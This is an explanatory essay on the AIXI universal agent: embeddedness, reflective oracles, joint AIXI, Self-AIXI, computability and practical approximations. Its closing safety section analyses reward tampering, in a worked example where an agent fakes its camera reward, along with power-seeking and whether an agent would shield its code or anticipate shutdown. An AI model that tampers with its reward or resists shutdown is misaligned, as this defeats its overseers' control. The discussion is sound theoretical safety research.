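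Hutter apparently expects the problem not to matter in practice. A commenter on *The Problem with AIXI* who had discussed it with him said he thinks an agent will learn to model itself by watching its own actions through its camera, as people see their own hand when they write. An AIXI researcher who read Bensinger's essay added that any learner, including a person, may drop an anvil on itself before learning that doing so is bad. One parent remarked that without supervision their children would have died from such mistakes. Bensinger conceded that if AIXI starts without a conception of death but eventually forms one, his criticism is "very wrong".

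These replies show that AIXI can learn about damage that it survives or sees happen to others, but not that it will learn in time. Some damage also removes the evidence the agent would need to learn from it. If the agent tampers with its memory and forgets having done so, it can't learn from the punishment that follows.

### When the world can read or change the agent

Nate Soares, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, also objected that a physical machine affects the world through more than its chosen outputs. For example, it gives off heat, and people can scan its memory. Suppose an inspector will give the agent a reward of 1 if its memory contains a program that will later return 0.4. An agent that could install such a program would gain 0.6. But AIXI-tl chooses only its outputs, so it can't choose to run a particular computation as a commitment that others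 can read.

One could connect AIXI-tl's outputs to its own source code. Soares replied that the result would no longer be AIXI-tl, and that we could say very little about how it would behave, or even whether its successor would still have a model of the environment.

A reader proposed a way around this. A larger program runs AIXI-tl and treats each of its outputs as new code for the whole machine. It saves a backup, runs the new code, then restores the backup. AIXI-tl still exchanges actions and percepts, but the machine as a whole rewrites itself. The reader acknowledged that AIXI-tl would have no control over the backup and wouldn't understand that it could die.

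Another reader argued that any self-rewriting agent without detailed knowledge of its world would probably replace itself with something useless. On this view, Soares's program won his example game because he knew the rules when he wrote it, not because the program was embedded. Soares accepted that a variant of AIXI-tl might learn to win, but thought this was a backwards way to study self-modification.

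Soares also claimed that AIXI-tl "wouldn't pay a penny" to stop a cosmic ray from corrupting its code. One defender of AIXI tried to refute this by describing a program that simulates the room in full physical detail, including the computer that runs the agent. While writing it out, the defender noticed that the program still separated the agent from its environment, and conceded the point. The program receives the agent's next action from outside at every step, so a cosmic ray can change the simulated memory without changing what the agent does next.

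The concession may have gone too far, because another program could ignore the action it receives and compute what the damaged computer would do instead. That program is also in AIXI's class, but the agent needs evidence to prefer it. A later defence of AIXI suggests that the agent might get this evidence by noticing that some of its observed actions were not optimal, and infer that the world can interfere with how its choices are carried out.

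This reply doesn't cover the inspector, because the agent still can't choose its own computations. According to the same defence, people would have similar trouble if a doctor agreed to treat them only if a brain scan showed a particular pattern, because they have little control over individual neurons. Its suggestion is to treat some of the agent's internal computations as actions and their results as percepts, which would help with an inspector who looks only at those computations.

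### The grain of truth problem

Most of the defenders' replies rely on the agent learning from experience. The standard guarantee for Bayesian learning requires a grain of truth, so when two Bayesian agents interact, each agent's prior must give positive weight to the policy the other follows.

We need a large class of policies that also contains the Bayes-optimal policies for agents who are uncertain about that class. Such a class is difficult to find because each of these optimal policies depends on a prior. AIXI's class doesn't work because it excludes AIXI. Adding AIXI doesn't help, because the Bayes-optimal policy for the larger class will generally be even harder to compute and so fall outside that class too.

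Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano introduced a solution in 2015, called a reflective oracle. An oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions no ordinary program can answer. A reflective oracle takes a number $p$ and a program, which may itself consult the oracle. It must answer yes if the program outputs 1 with probability greater than $p$, and no if the probability is less than $p$. If the probability is exactly $p$, the oracle may answer at random.

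The random answers prevent a paradox. A program could ask the oracle whether the program itself will output 1 with probability greater than ½, then output 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. If the oracle always gave the same answer, that answer would be false. If the oracle answers yes half the time, the program outputs 1 with probability exactly ½, which is a case where the oracle is allowed to answer at random.

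The same idea lets two agents predict each other. Suppose each shows heads or tails, and the first wins if the coins match while the second wins if they differ. If the first agent were more likely to show heads, the second would always show tails, and then the first would switch to tails too. Their predictions are consistent only if each shows heads half the time. Neither can then do better by changing its own probabilities, so they are in a Nash equilibrium.

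Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016) solved the grain of truth problem by using reflective oracles to construct a class of policies. The class contains every computable policy and the Bayes-optimal policies for a wide range of priors over the class. An agent in this class can therefore give positive weight to a world that contains other agents like itself.

Agents that can predict one another don't necessarily act well, because Bayes-optimal agents may still explore too little. Leike and colleagues proved that Thompson sampling agents do come arbitrarily close to a Nash equilibrium in any unknown computable multi-agent environment.

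*Formalizing Embeddedness Failures* calls the version of AIXI with a reflective oracle an excellent and perhaps underappreciated approach to embeddedness. One reason is that a program can compute some reflective oracle in the limit, by making guesses that eventually settle. This gives a randomised algorithm that one can stop at any time for an approximate answer, and no one has shown as good a result for AIXI itself. The main limitation is that the agent still has unlimited computing power, so it is unclear how it would treat opportunities to improve itself.

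Reflective oracles don't resolve the 2003 challenge either. In a prisoner's dilemma played once, if each agent knows that its move doesn't affect the other's, both defect, which is the game's only Nash equilibrium.

### Predicting actions and percepts together

Wyeth and Hutter study a more direct way to remove the boundary. Their "joint AIXI" uses Solomonoff's predictor on the whole history, so each candidate has to predict the agent's actions as well as its percepts. The weight of candidate $\nu_i$ after history $h$ and a possible next action $a$ is

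$$w_i(ha) = w_i\,\frac{\nu_i(ha)}{\xi_U(ha)}$$

where $\xi_U$ is the mixture of all the candidates. In AIXI, actions leave the weights unchanged until a percept arrives. Here an action is itself evidence about which world the agent is in.

In the prisoner's dilemma above, suppose two worlds are equally likely. In one, each player cooperates with probability 0.9, and in the other with probability 0.1. If the agent treats its own move as evidence, cooperating raises the probability of the cooperative world to 0.9. The other player then cooperates with probability $0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.82$.

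| How the agent treats its own move | Chance the other cooperates if it cooperates | Chance the other cooperates if it defects | Value of cooperating | Value of defecting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As an input from outside | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| As evidence about the world | 0.82 | 0.18 | 0.49 | 0.34 |

An agent that follows evidential decision theory chooses the action that would be the best news, whereas one that follows causal decision theory considers only what the action causes. The evidential agent cooperates here, but its rule has a well-known weakness. If machines in well-run laboratories tend to print long reports, the agent might print one because that would be evidence that its laboratory is well run, even though printing does nothing to improve the laboratory.

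Wyeth and Hutter also show that the Cartesian boundary amounts to assuming, in the prior, that the agent's policy and the environment are independent. Under this assumption, joint prediction gives the same mixture environment as AIXI's, up to a constant factor. Joint AIXI therefore differs from AIXI in allowing the policy and the environment to be correlated.

The drawback of joint AIXI is a weaker guarantee about prediction. In the simplest possible environment, each percept copies the latest action, as the mirror program does. Wyeth and Hutter prove that even here, for some sequence of actions, the probability that joint AIXI's mixture gives to the whole sequence of correct percepts falls to zero. The probabilities of individual percepts multiply, so a predictor that gives the correct percept a probability of only 0.9 on 50 occasions gives the whole sequence a probability of at most about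 0.5 per cent. AIXI's own mixture always gives the correct sequence at least a fixed positive probability, because it contains this environment with a fixed weight.

Normalisation solves this problem in deterministic environments. The normalised predictor eventually gives the correct percept a probability close to 1, whatever the actions are. Together, these results imply that, in the limit, any probability the original predictor doesn't give to the correct percept is missing rather than assigned to wrong percepts. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that the positive result extends to random environments, but the question is open.

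The negative result also does not rule out that joint AIXI does well, because the result assumes that an adversary picks the actions. Joint AIXI picks its own actions and may never produce the sequence an adversary would pick, so nobody knows whether it learns to behave well in reasonable environments.

### Agents that expect to be themselves

Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues, in *Self-Predictive Universal AI*, define an agent called Self-AIXI that is uncertain about its own policy as well as its environment. It chooses the action that it expects to yield the most reward if it afterwards behaves as it predicts it will. The theory assumes that the policies the agent considers for itself include an optimal one, a condition that reflective oracles can satisfy.

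An agent that predicts its own behaviour could have a reason to protect its code. Suppose a shield against cosmic rays reduces the agent's total reward by 0.1, and without it there is a 1 per cent chance that a ray will damage the agent's program. The undamaged agent receives a reward of 1 per step, while a damaged one would act at random and receive 0.5. An agent that assumes it will always choose the best action expects no benefit from the shield. If it predicts that it would act at random after damage, then with 100 steps left it expects to lose $0.01 \times 0.5 \times 100 = 0.5$ without the shield. This is more than 0.1, so it chooses the shield. It still needs evidence, or a suitable prior, to make that prediction.

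Self-AIXI keeps its beliefs about itself independent of its beliefs about the environment. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* drops this assumption. Its agents consider "universes", each describing the agent together with everything around it, including other agents. A reflective oracle lets the class of universes they consider contain the true one, even when several such agents are in it.

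The preference for short programs then favours universes with similar agents, because a program can describe two similar agents more briefly than two unrelated ones. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 bits to describe. Adding an exact copy might take 20 more bits, while adding a particular unrelated agent of the same size takes another 1,000. The copy is then $2^{980}$ times as probable as that particular agent. There are up to $2^{1000}$ agents of that size, so the agent shouldn't assume that it has met a copy, but about 20 bits of evidence can make this likely. Once the agent believes it is playing the prisoner's dilemma against a copy, it expects the copy to choose as it does, so it cooperates.

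If the true universe is in the class, these agents' predictions converge to the truth, as AIXI's do, but the guarantee now also covers predictions of their own actions. Their policies are also approximately optimal given their beliefs. Meulemans, Nasser and their co-authors prove that the agents converge to a "subjective embedded equilibrium", in which each agent responds almost optimally to its own beliefs about the universe, including how its choices are correlated with those of others.

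The agents lose the assurance that their behaviour is a best response in the ordinary sense. In a Nash equilibrium, no player can gain by changing its move while the others keep theirs fixed, but a cooperator facing its copy would gain by defecting if the copy's move stayed fixed. The paper treats this test as the wrong one for similar agents, because their choices tend to change together. It defines a separate "embedded equilibrium", in which agents respond optimally to the similarities that actually exist, but the convergence result covers only the subjective version.

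The difference matters because an agent can predict correctly what will happen and still be wrong about what would have happened if it had acted differently. If two copies have always defected, each may correctly predict that the other will defect again, but wrongly believe that its own cooperation wouldn't change that. Like the agent that never tries action R, each copy will observe nothing that corrects the mistake unless it cooperates.

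## Does the formalism describe ideal behaviour or prescribe a design?

The arguments about anvils and copies depend partly on what AIXI is for. If someone plans to build a machine by approximating AIXI, any flaw in AIXI is also a flaw in that plan. If AIXI only defines a problem, the flaw means the definition needs work, but a machine built another way may not share it.

People have read the formalism as a definition, as an upper bound and as a recipe. In chess, one formula serves all three purposes. Searching every continuation to the end of the game defines perfect play and sets a standard that no player can beat. Programmers can approximate this search by looking a few moves ahead and estimating the rest. Hutter cites such approximations as an example of turning a general principle into a working program.

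| Reading | What it claims | What would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | The equation states exactly what problem a general agent has to solve | Its answers match careful judgement about what an intelligent agent should do |
| Upper bound | No agent can do better by the theory's own measure | A proof of this, and a way to measure how far real agents fall short |
| Recipe | Better approximations of AIXI will be better general agents | Approximations that keep improving with more computing power and beat their rivals at the same cost |

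### Who holds which reading

In his 2012 survey, Hutter calls AIXI "more a theory or formal definition rather than an algorithm". He also calls it a gold standard that practical programs should aim for, and he expects approximations of it to lead to more intelligent machines. He and Tom Everitt later described the theory as a high-level blueprint for practical agents.

Other sources make weaker claims for the theory. *2006* (2007), a history of AI with an outlook on its future, calls it "a yardstick" for practical approaches. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The AIXI Architecture* describes Hutter's equation as a formal model of what AI researchers should construct, but "far from being a blueprint for a solution", because no program can solve it in general.

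Nate Soares argues that building a general AI does not reduce to building better and better approximations of AIXI. He considered this a fairly weak and obvious claim, and a defender of AIXI who had argued with him at length largely agreed. Soares also disputes that AIXI is an upper bound, because he thinks even a working AIXI-tl would not be an ideal agent in a world that can read or alter its memory.

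Yudkowsky valued AIXI in 2003 because its definition is complete. He complained that people could defend an informal plan for safe AI by promising that a future feature would fix each flaw. When he explained to Bill Hibbard why reward alone would not make an AI friendly, Hibbard replied that Yudkowsky had left out an algorithm for working out which past actions deserve credit for a reward. Nobody can add features to AIXI in this way, so if someone intuitively thinks AIXI would be safe, a critic can show exactly where that intuition fails.

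Yudkowsky proposed a test to Ben Goertzel, who was building an AI system called Novamente. He said Goertzel was not ready to build a superhuman AI if he could not see how his own approach to teaching an AI morality would fail with AIXI. Goertzel answered that what he noticed about AIXI in a few spare moments was weak evidence of what his team would notice in a system they understood far better.

Muehlhauser and Hibbard treat the theory as "exploratory engineering", Eric Drexler's term for working out what physical law permits before anyone can build it. Their examples include the study of spaceflight before Sputnik. They apply the idea only to computable variants of AIXI, since nobody could build AIXI itself. They report that some experts doubt that approximating AIXI will lead to human-level AI.

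### Using AIXI as a yardstick

Genewein and colleagues describe AIXI as the strongest known theoretical upper bound on machine intelligence. They compare the theory to thermodynamics, which is not a direct guide to building a modern combustion engine. Thermodynamics does give engineers a usable limit. For example, an engine working between 900 and 300 kelvin can convert at most two thirds of the heat it absorbs into work.

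The limit for agents is harder to use because nobody can compute AIXI's score or, in general, any other agent's. We can compare agents with the limit in small worlds where the calculation is possible. In the first version of the L and R example, with 100 steps, the best policy has an expected reward of 59.6 units, while always playing L has an expected reward of 50. For the full class of environments, the theory proves only that no agent scores higher than AIXI, and the scores depend on the choice of universal machine.

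### How hard AIXI is to compute

Leike and Hutter give a short proof that no program can compute AIXI's actions, whichever universal machine defines its prior. If such a program existed, someone could write an environment that runs it to compute AIXI's next action. The environment would give a reward of 0 as long as the agent acts as AIXI would, and a reward of 1 forever after the agent first acts differently.

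Suppose this environment has a prior weight of 1/1,000 and AIXI receives only zeros in it. AIXI's predictions about its own rewards become accurate, so the value it expects from its policy eventually falls below 1/1,000. But the environment has predicted every percept correctly, so its weight is still at least 1/1,000, and in this environment a single deviation earns the maximum reward from then on. Deviating is therefore worth at least 1/1,000, which is more than AIXI expects from its own policy. This contradicts the fact that AIXI always takes the action with the highest expected value.

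A program might still approach AIXI's actions through guesses that eventually stop changing, but ties can prevent this. Suppose two actions have the same value, and a program's estimates for them are 0.51 and 0.49, then 0.499 and 0.501, and so on. If the program always picks the action with the higher estimate, it may switch back and forth forever. If it instead keeps its current choice until the other action looks better by at least 0.01, it eventually stops switching, and its final choice is at most 0.01 worse than the best.

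The older definition of value counts only histories that never end, which creates another obstacle. With discounted rewards and certain universal machines, no program can settle even on nearly optimal actions by revising its guesses. Leike and Hutter remove this obstacle with a definition that counts rewards as they arrive. Under their definition, a program can approach in the limit an infinite-horizon agent whose value is within any chosen margin of the best, and that margin can shrink over time.

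Hutter's 2012 survey calls AIXI itself computable in the limit, but it considers an agent with a fixed lifetime. A program can approach the values of such an agent's actions in the limit, so only ties between actions can prevent it from computing the agent's choices in the limit.

The difficulty of computing AIXI's actions comes mainly from learning rather than planning. If an agent knows its environment, and the environment's probabilities are computable and always add up to one, a program can compute nearly optimal actions. AIXI doesn't know its environment, so it has to weigh every program that could be producing its percepts, and no general method can determine whether a program that is still running will ever produce another percept.

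Even the version that a program can approach in the limit is of little direct use, because a robot with a deadline has to act on the program's current guess, and there is no way to know how good that guess is.

### Searching through all short programs

AIXI-tl considers programs of limited length and running time as candidate agents, not candidate worlds. Each program outputs an action and an estimate of the reward it will earn, and AIXI-tl follows the program with the highest estimate. To avoid selecting a program because its estimate is inflated, AIXI-tl first searches all proofs up to a fixed length and admits only programs that it proves never overestimate their own value.

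*AGI Mail-archiv (excerpt on AIXI)* describes AIXI-tl as at least as intelligent as any other program within the length limit, up to constant factors. It calls the work "more exciting theoretically than pragmatically" because those constants include the computation needed to try every other program first.

AIXI-tl requires an enormous amount of computation. A hundred bits can store only about 12 letters of text, but there are about $10^{30}$ programs of that length. A machine that performs $10^{18}$ steps per second would need about 40,000 years to run each of them for a single step. AIXI-tl runs all the admitted programs again before every action, and each additional bit of program length roughly doubles the number of candidates.

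Another contributor replied with a personal estimate that the exponent could be small enough in practice for human-level AI on ordinary chips. Experience with search suggests otherwise. Genewein and colleagues note that giving brute-force search more computing power fails on almost all realistic problems, and even on chess. Progress has come from searching more efficiently, with better prior assumptions, heuristics and learned estimates of value.

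Hutter's survey lists several other attempts. One program, the Optimal Ordered Problem Solver, learned to solve the Towers of Hanoi puzzle for any number of disks. A direct brute-force approximation of AIXI is feasible in repeated games where each player has only two moves, such as the prisoner's dilemma. In limited experiments, it performed as the theory predicts.

### The Monte Carlo version

The most successful direct approximation of AIXI up to 2012 was MC-AIXI-CTW, which Joel Veness and colleagues published in 2011. It replaces the two impossible parts of AIXI's calculation, weighing all programs and examining all futures, with methods an ordinary computer can run.

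The program learns using context tree weighting, a method from data compression. Each candidate model predicts the next bit of a percept from the last few bits of the history. Some models use more bits than others, and the number a model uses can depend on the values of those bits. As *AIXIjs* explains, the method mixes all these models and weights them by their complexity. If each model can use at most five bits, there are 458,330 models. Because they share many parts, the program can update the whole mixture by changing six entries in a tree for each new bit.

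For example, suppose the bits alternate between 0 and 1. Both values occur about equally often, so a model that ignores the order of the bits keeps giving the next bit a probability of around one half. A model that predicts from the previous bit soon learns the pattern. It starts with a quarter of the simpler model's weight because it is more complex. But after 20 bits, the data favour it by about 185,000 to 1, so its weight is about 46,000 times the simpler model's.

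To plan, the program uses Monte Carlo tree search, which samples possible futures from the learned model. In each simulation it picks the action with the highest value of

$$\text{average return so far} + \sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{n}}$$

where $N$ is the number of simulations so far and $n$ is the number that tried this action. (In practice a constant scales the second term.) Suppose that after 100 simulations, one action has an average of 0.6 over 90 trials and another has an average of 0.5 over 10. Their scores are about 0.83 and 1.18, so the next simulation tries the second action. As the number of simulations grows, the estimates approach those of a full expectimax calculation in the learned model.

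The program MC-AIXI-CTW learned to play noughts and crosses, a three-card form of poker, and Pac-Man without being told the rules. In 2012 Hutter called this a practical breakthrough that had silenced the criticism that the theory was only a theory. He thought it would be sensational if a single algorithm could learn hundreds of 1980s arcade games by trial and error, and he considered this feasible for a variant of MC-AIXI-CTW.

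A few years later, a single algorithm, DQN, did learn dozens of such games. DQN is a neural network that learns which actions lead to high returns without planning or modelling its environment, and it does not approximate AIXI. Catt and colleagues class MC-AIXI-CTW as both practical and Bayes-optimal, but they class DQN, the method that scaled up, as practical but not Bayes-optimal.

MC-AIXI-CTW's optimality also applies only to its own small class of models, and only as far as its search is accurate. Its models use only a limited stretch of recent history, so the agent can never learn that a percept depends on something earlier. Hutter named long-term memory and better planning heuristics as the main extensions it needed.

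### Predicting one's own actions instead of planning

Planning by simulation wastes work, because the agent has to plan again after each new observation. AlphaZero and MuZero, two game-playing systems, save some of this work by training a network to predict the moves that their search selects. Catt and colleagues wanted to know whether a universal agent could rely on such predictions entirely. Their agent, Self-AIXI, which the previous section introduced, keeps a mixture $\zeta$ of policies it might be following, along with the usual mixture $\xi$ of environments. It updates $\zeta$ by Bayes' rule on its own actions. After a history $h$, it takes the action

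$$a^{*} = \arg\max_{a} Q^{\zeta}_{\xi}(h, a)$$

where $Q^{\zeta}_{\xi}(h,a)$ is the expected return if the agent takes action $a$ now and afterwards behaves as $\zeta$ predicts.

The agent improves because it makes choices that it estimates are at least as good as what $\zeta$ would have done. As $\zeta$ learns from these choices, it comes to predict the better behaviour, and the agent's next choice can improve on that.

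This process can also get stuck. Suppose that in each round the agent can stay, which earns 0.5 at the end of the round, or go on to another choice, where left earns 0 and right earns 1. The agent knows these rules. AIXI would go on and choose right. Self-AIXI considers two policies for itself, both of which always stay. If they ever did go on, the first, with weight 0.4, would choose right, and the second, with weight 0.6, would choose left. Going on therefore seems to be worth 0.4, so the agent stays. The first candidate is its true policy, since it would choose right if it did go on. But as long as it stays, both candidates predict its actions equally well, so the weights never change.

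Catt and colleagues prove that Self-AIXI's expected performance converges to AIXI's, but they exclude such cases by assuming that the agent's average shortfall is not much larger after the least favourable action than after the actions it actually takes. They conjecture that this assumption holds except in exotic cases. Kim and Lee, crediting Cole Wyeth, call the assumptions unjustified and instead have the agent take a random action at a small fixed rate. In the example, the agent will eventually go on by accident and choose right. It then predicts that it would choose right again, so going on looks better than staying.

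The repaired agent eventually comes within a margin of the best attainable value, and the margin depends on how often it acts at random. Because it never stops taking random actions, it risks making a permanent mistake in worlds where such mistakes are possible, like any agent that explores forever.

Catt and colleagues also compared approximations of the two agents, both of which used context tree weighting. The Self-AIXI version did better in three environments and equally well in the other two. The exact agent is still uncomputable. Their proof also requires a class of policies that includes the agent's own, and they left finding interesting classes of this kind to future work.

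### Can a pretrained model supply the predictor?

If an agent can replace planning with prediction, it depends mostly on its predictor. Kim and Lee's AIQI, which predicts only its own returns, is another agent that does this. Genewein and colleagues combine these results with an argument about where a powerful general predictor could come from.

A neural network can learn to make Bayesian predictions without applying Bayes' rule. Suppose it is trained on many sequences from the slot machines that pay out with probability 0.2 or 0.8 and have prior weights of 0.8 and 0.2 respectively. Each sequence records the results of repeated plays on one machine, picked at random according to these weights. Among the sequences that begin with a payout, half come from each kind of machine, so the next play pays out half the time. Among those that begin with two payouts, the next play pays out 68 per cent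 of the time. Training penalises the network for giving low probabilities to what comes next, so it does best by predicting 0.5 and 0.68, the same probabilities that Bayes' rule gives.

If randomly chosen programs on a universal machine generated the training sequences, the best predictions would be those of Solomonoff induction. Genewein and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by Grau-Moya and others for the claim that this kind of training could in principle achieve those predictions. A real network only approximates them, because its size is limited and each program that generates data can run only for a limited time.

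Genewein and colleagues then apply the idea to large language models, suggesting that one can view training on internet-scale data as a resource-limited approximation of universal compression, an approximation that improves with scale. Compression and prediction are closely related because one can use a good predictor to encode likely data in few bits. To get a general agent, the AIXI recipe would add explicit planning, including search while the model is in use.

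They call these arguments neither complete nor conclusive. The arguments assume that networks are expressive enough, and training methods powerful enough, to find the right predictions. It is unclear how much of the planning the recipe requires is supplied by the software around current models, or how much models trained by reinforcement learning plan implicitly. Current models also have clear limitations in continual learning, very long contexts and robust planning.

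Another problem, which Genewein and colleagues mention in passing, is that records of other people's decisions may not show what an action causes. Suppose a drug raises the survival rate from 20 to 60 per cent in severe cases and from 90 to 95 per cent in mild ones. Half of all cases are severe, and doctors give the drug only to those. If the records don't mention severity, they show that 60 per cent of patients survive with the drug and 90 per cent without it. A planner that used a predictor trained on these records to choose between the actions would withhold the drug. Yet giving it to everyone would save 77.5 per cent of patients, and giving it to no one would save 55 per cent. AIXI's mixture treats the agent's own actions as inputs, so it doesn't take giving the drug as evidence that the patient is severely ill. A predictor trained on text has no built-in distinction between actions and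 observations.

The resemblance between AIXI and pretrained models is weak evidence for the recipe, because researchers did not derive these models from the theory. Genewein and colleagues, who include Hutter and Legg, concede that the theory is arguably not the main driver of modern AI developments. The evidence would be stronger if researchers could use the theory to predict which changes to a model would help before trying them.

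Kim and Lee make a more modest claim. The theory assumes a perfect learner, and so sets aside practical difficulties such as networks that forget old tasks when they learn new ones. Researchers can then use it to study what an agent should learn to predict if learning works. On this view, designers would use the theory to decide what to train a model for, but not how to train it.

### Do safety conclusions depend on the reading?

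Some safety arguments use only the definition of AIXI, so they don't depend on anyone building anything like it. For example, if AIXI would take control of its reward, then it is false that rewarding an agent for good behaviour will keep it safe however capable it becomes. Yudkowsky wanted to use the formalism this way. Someone defending the claim can add a condition that AIXI doesn't meet, such as a short horizon, which makes clear what the safety of the real system depends on.

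A conclusion about the ideal agent also applies to a real system that approximates it if the difference in value between the options is larger than the approximation's error. In the example of the box and the camera, honest work earns 0.6 per step and tampering with a sheet of paper marked "1" earns 1. Suppose an agent has learned that its reward follows the camera and that it can tamper safely. If its policy always comes within 0.01 of the best attainable value, it has to tamper, no matter how it computes its actions. If tampering earned only 0.605, the same agent could work honestly or tamper.

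Muehlhauser and Hibbard's warnings can hold even if approximating AIXI is not a workable way to build AI, because they depend on what an agent maximises and how well it does so, not on its method. But they require that the real system pursue the reward it receives, and it is still unclear how far trained networks do this.

Reassuring results are harder to apply to real systems. Catt and colleagues list several safety advantages of Self-AIXI, such as separate models of the world and of itself that people can analyse. But they warn that its guarantees, including those on interpretability, no longer hold if a black-box predictor replaces the Bayesian one. This warning would generally apply to a version built on a large language model, which they suggest as a practical route.

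Other conclusions depend on particular parts of an agent. For example, *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (2025) connects Self-AIXI with power-seeking, so its relevance to a real system depends on how closely that system resembles Self-AIXI. Kim and Lee hope that AIQI will help clarify which parts of the theory matter for safety. AIQI has no model of its world, so Hibbard's proposal to define an agent's utility in terms of such a model could not apply to it directly.

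AIXI's weaknesses may not carry over either. AIXI has trouble representing damage to its own hardware because it is defined as an agent outside the world. A language model is trained on text about computers, power supplies and people who switch machines off, so it could predict that someone might shut it down. Even if Soares is right that AIXI-tl would not give up anything to protect its code, a real system might.
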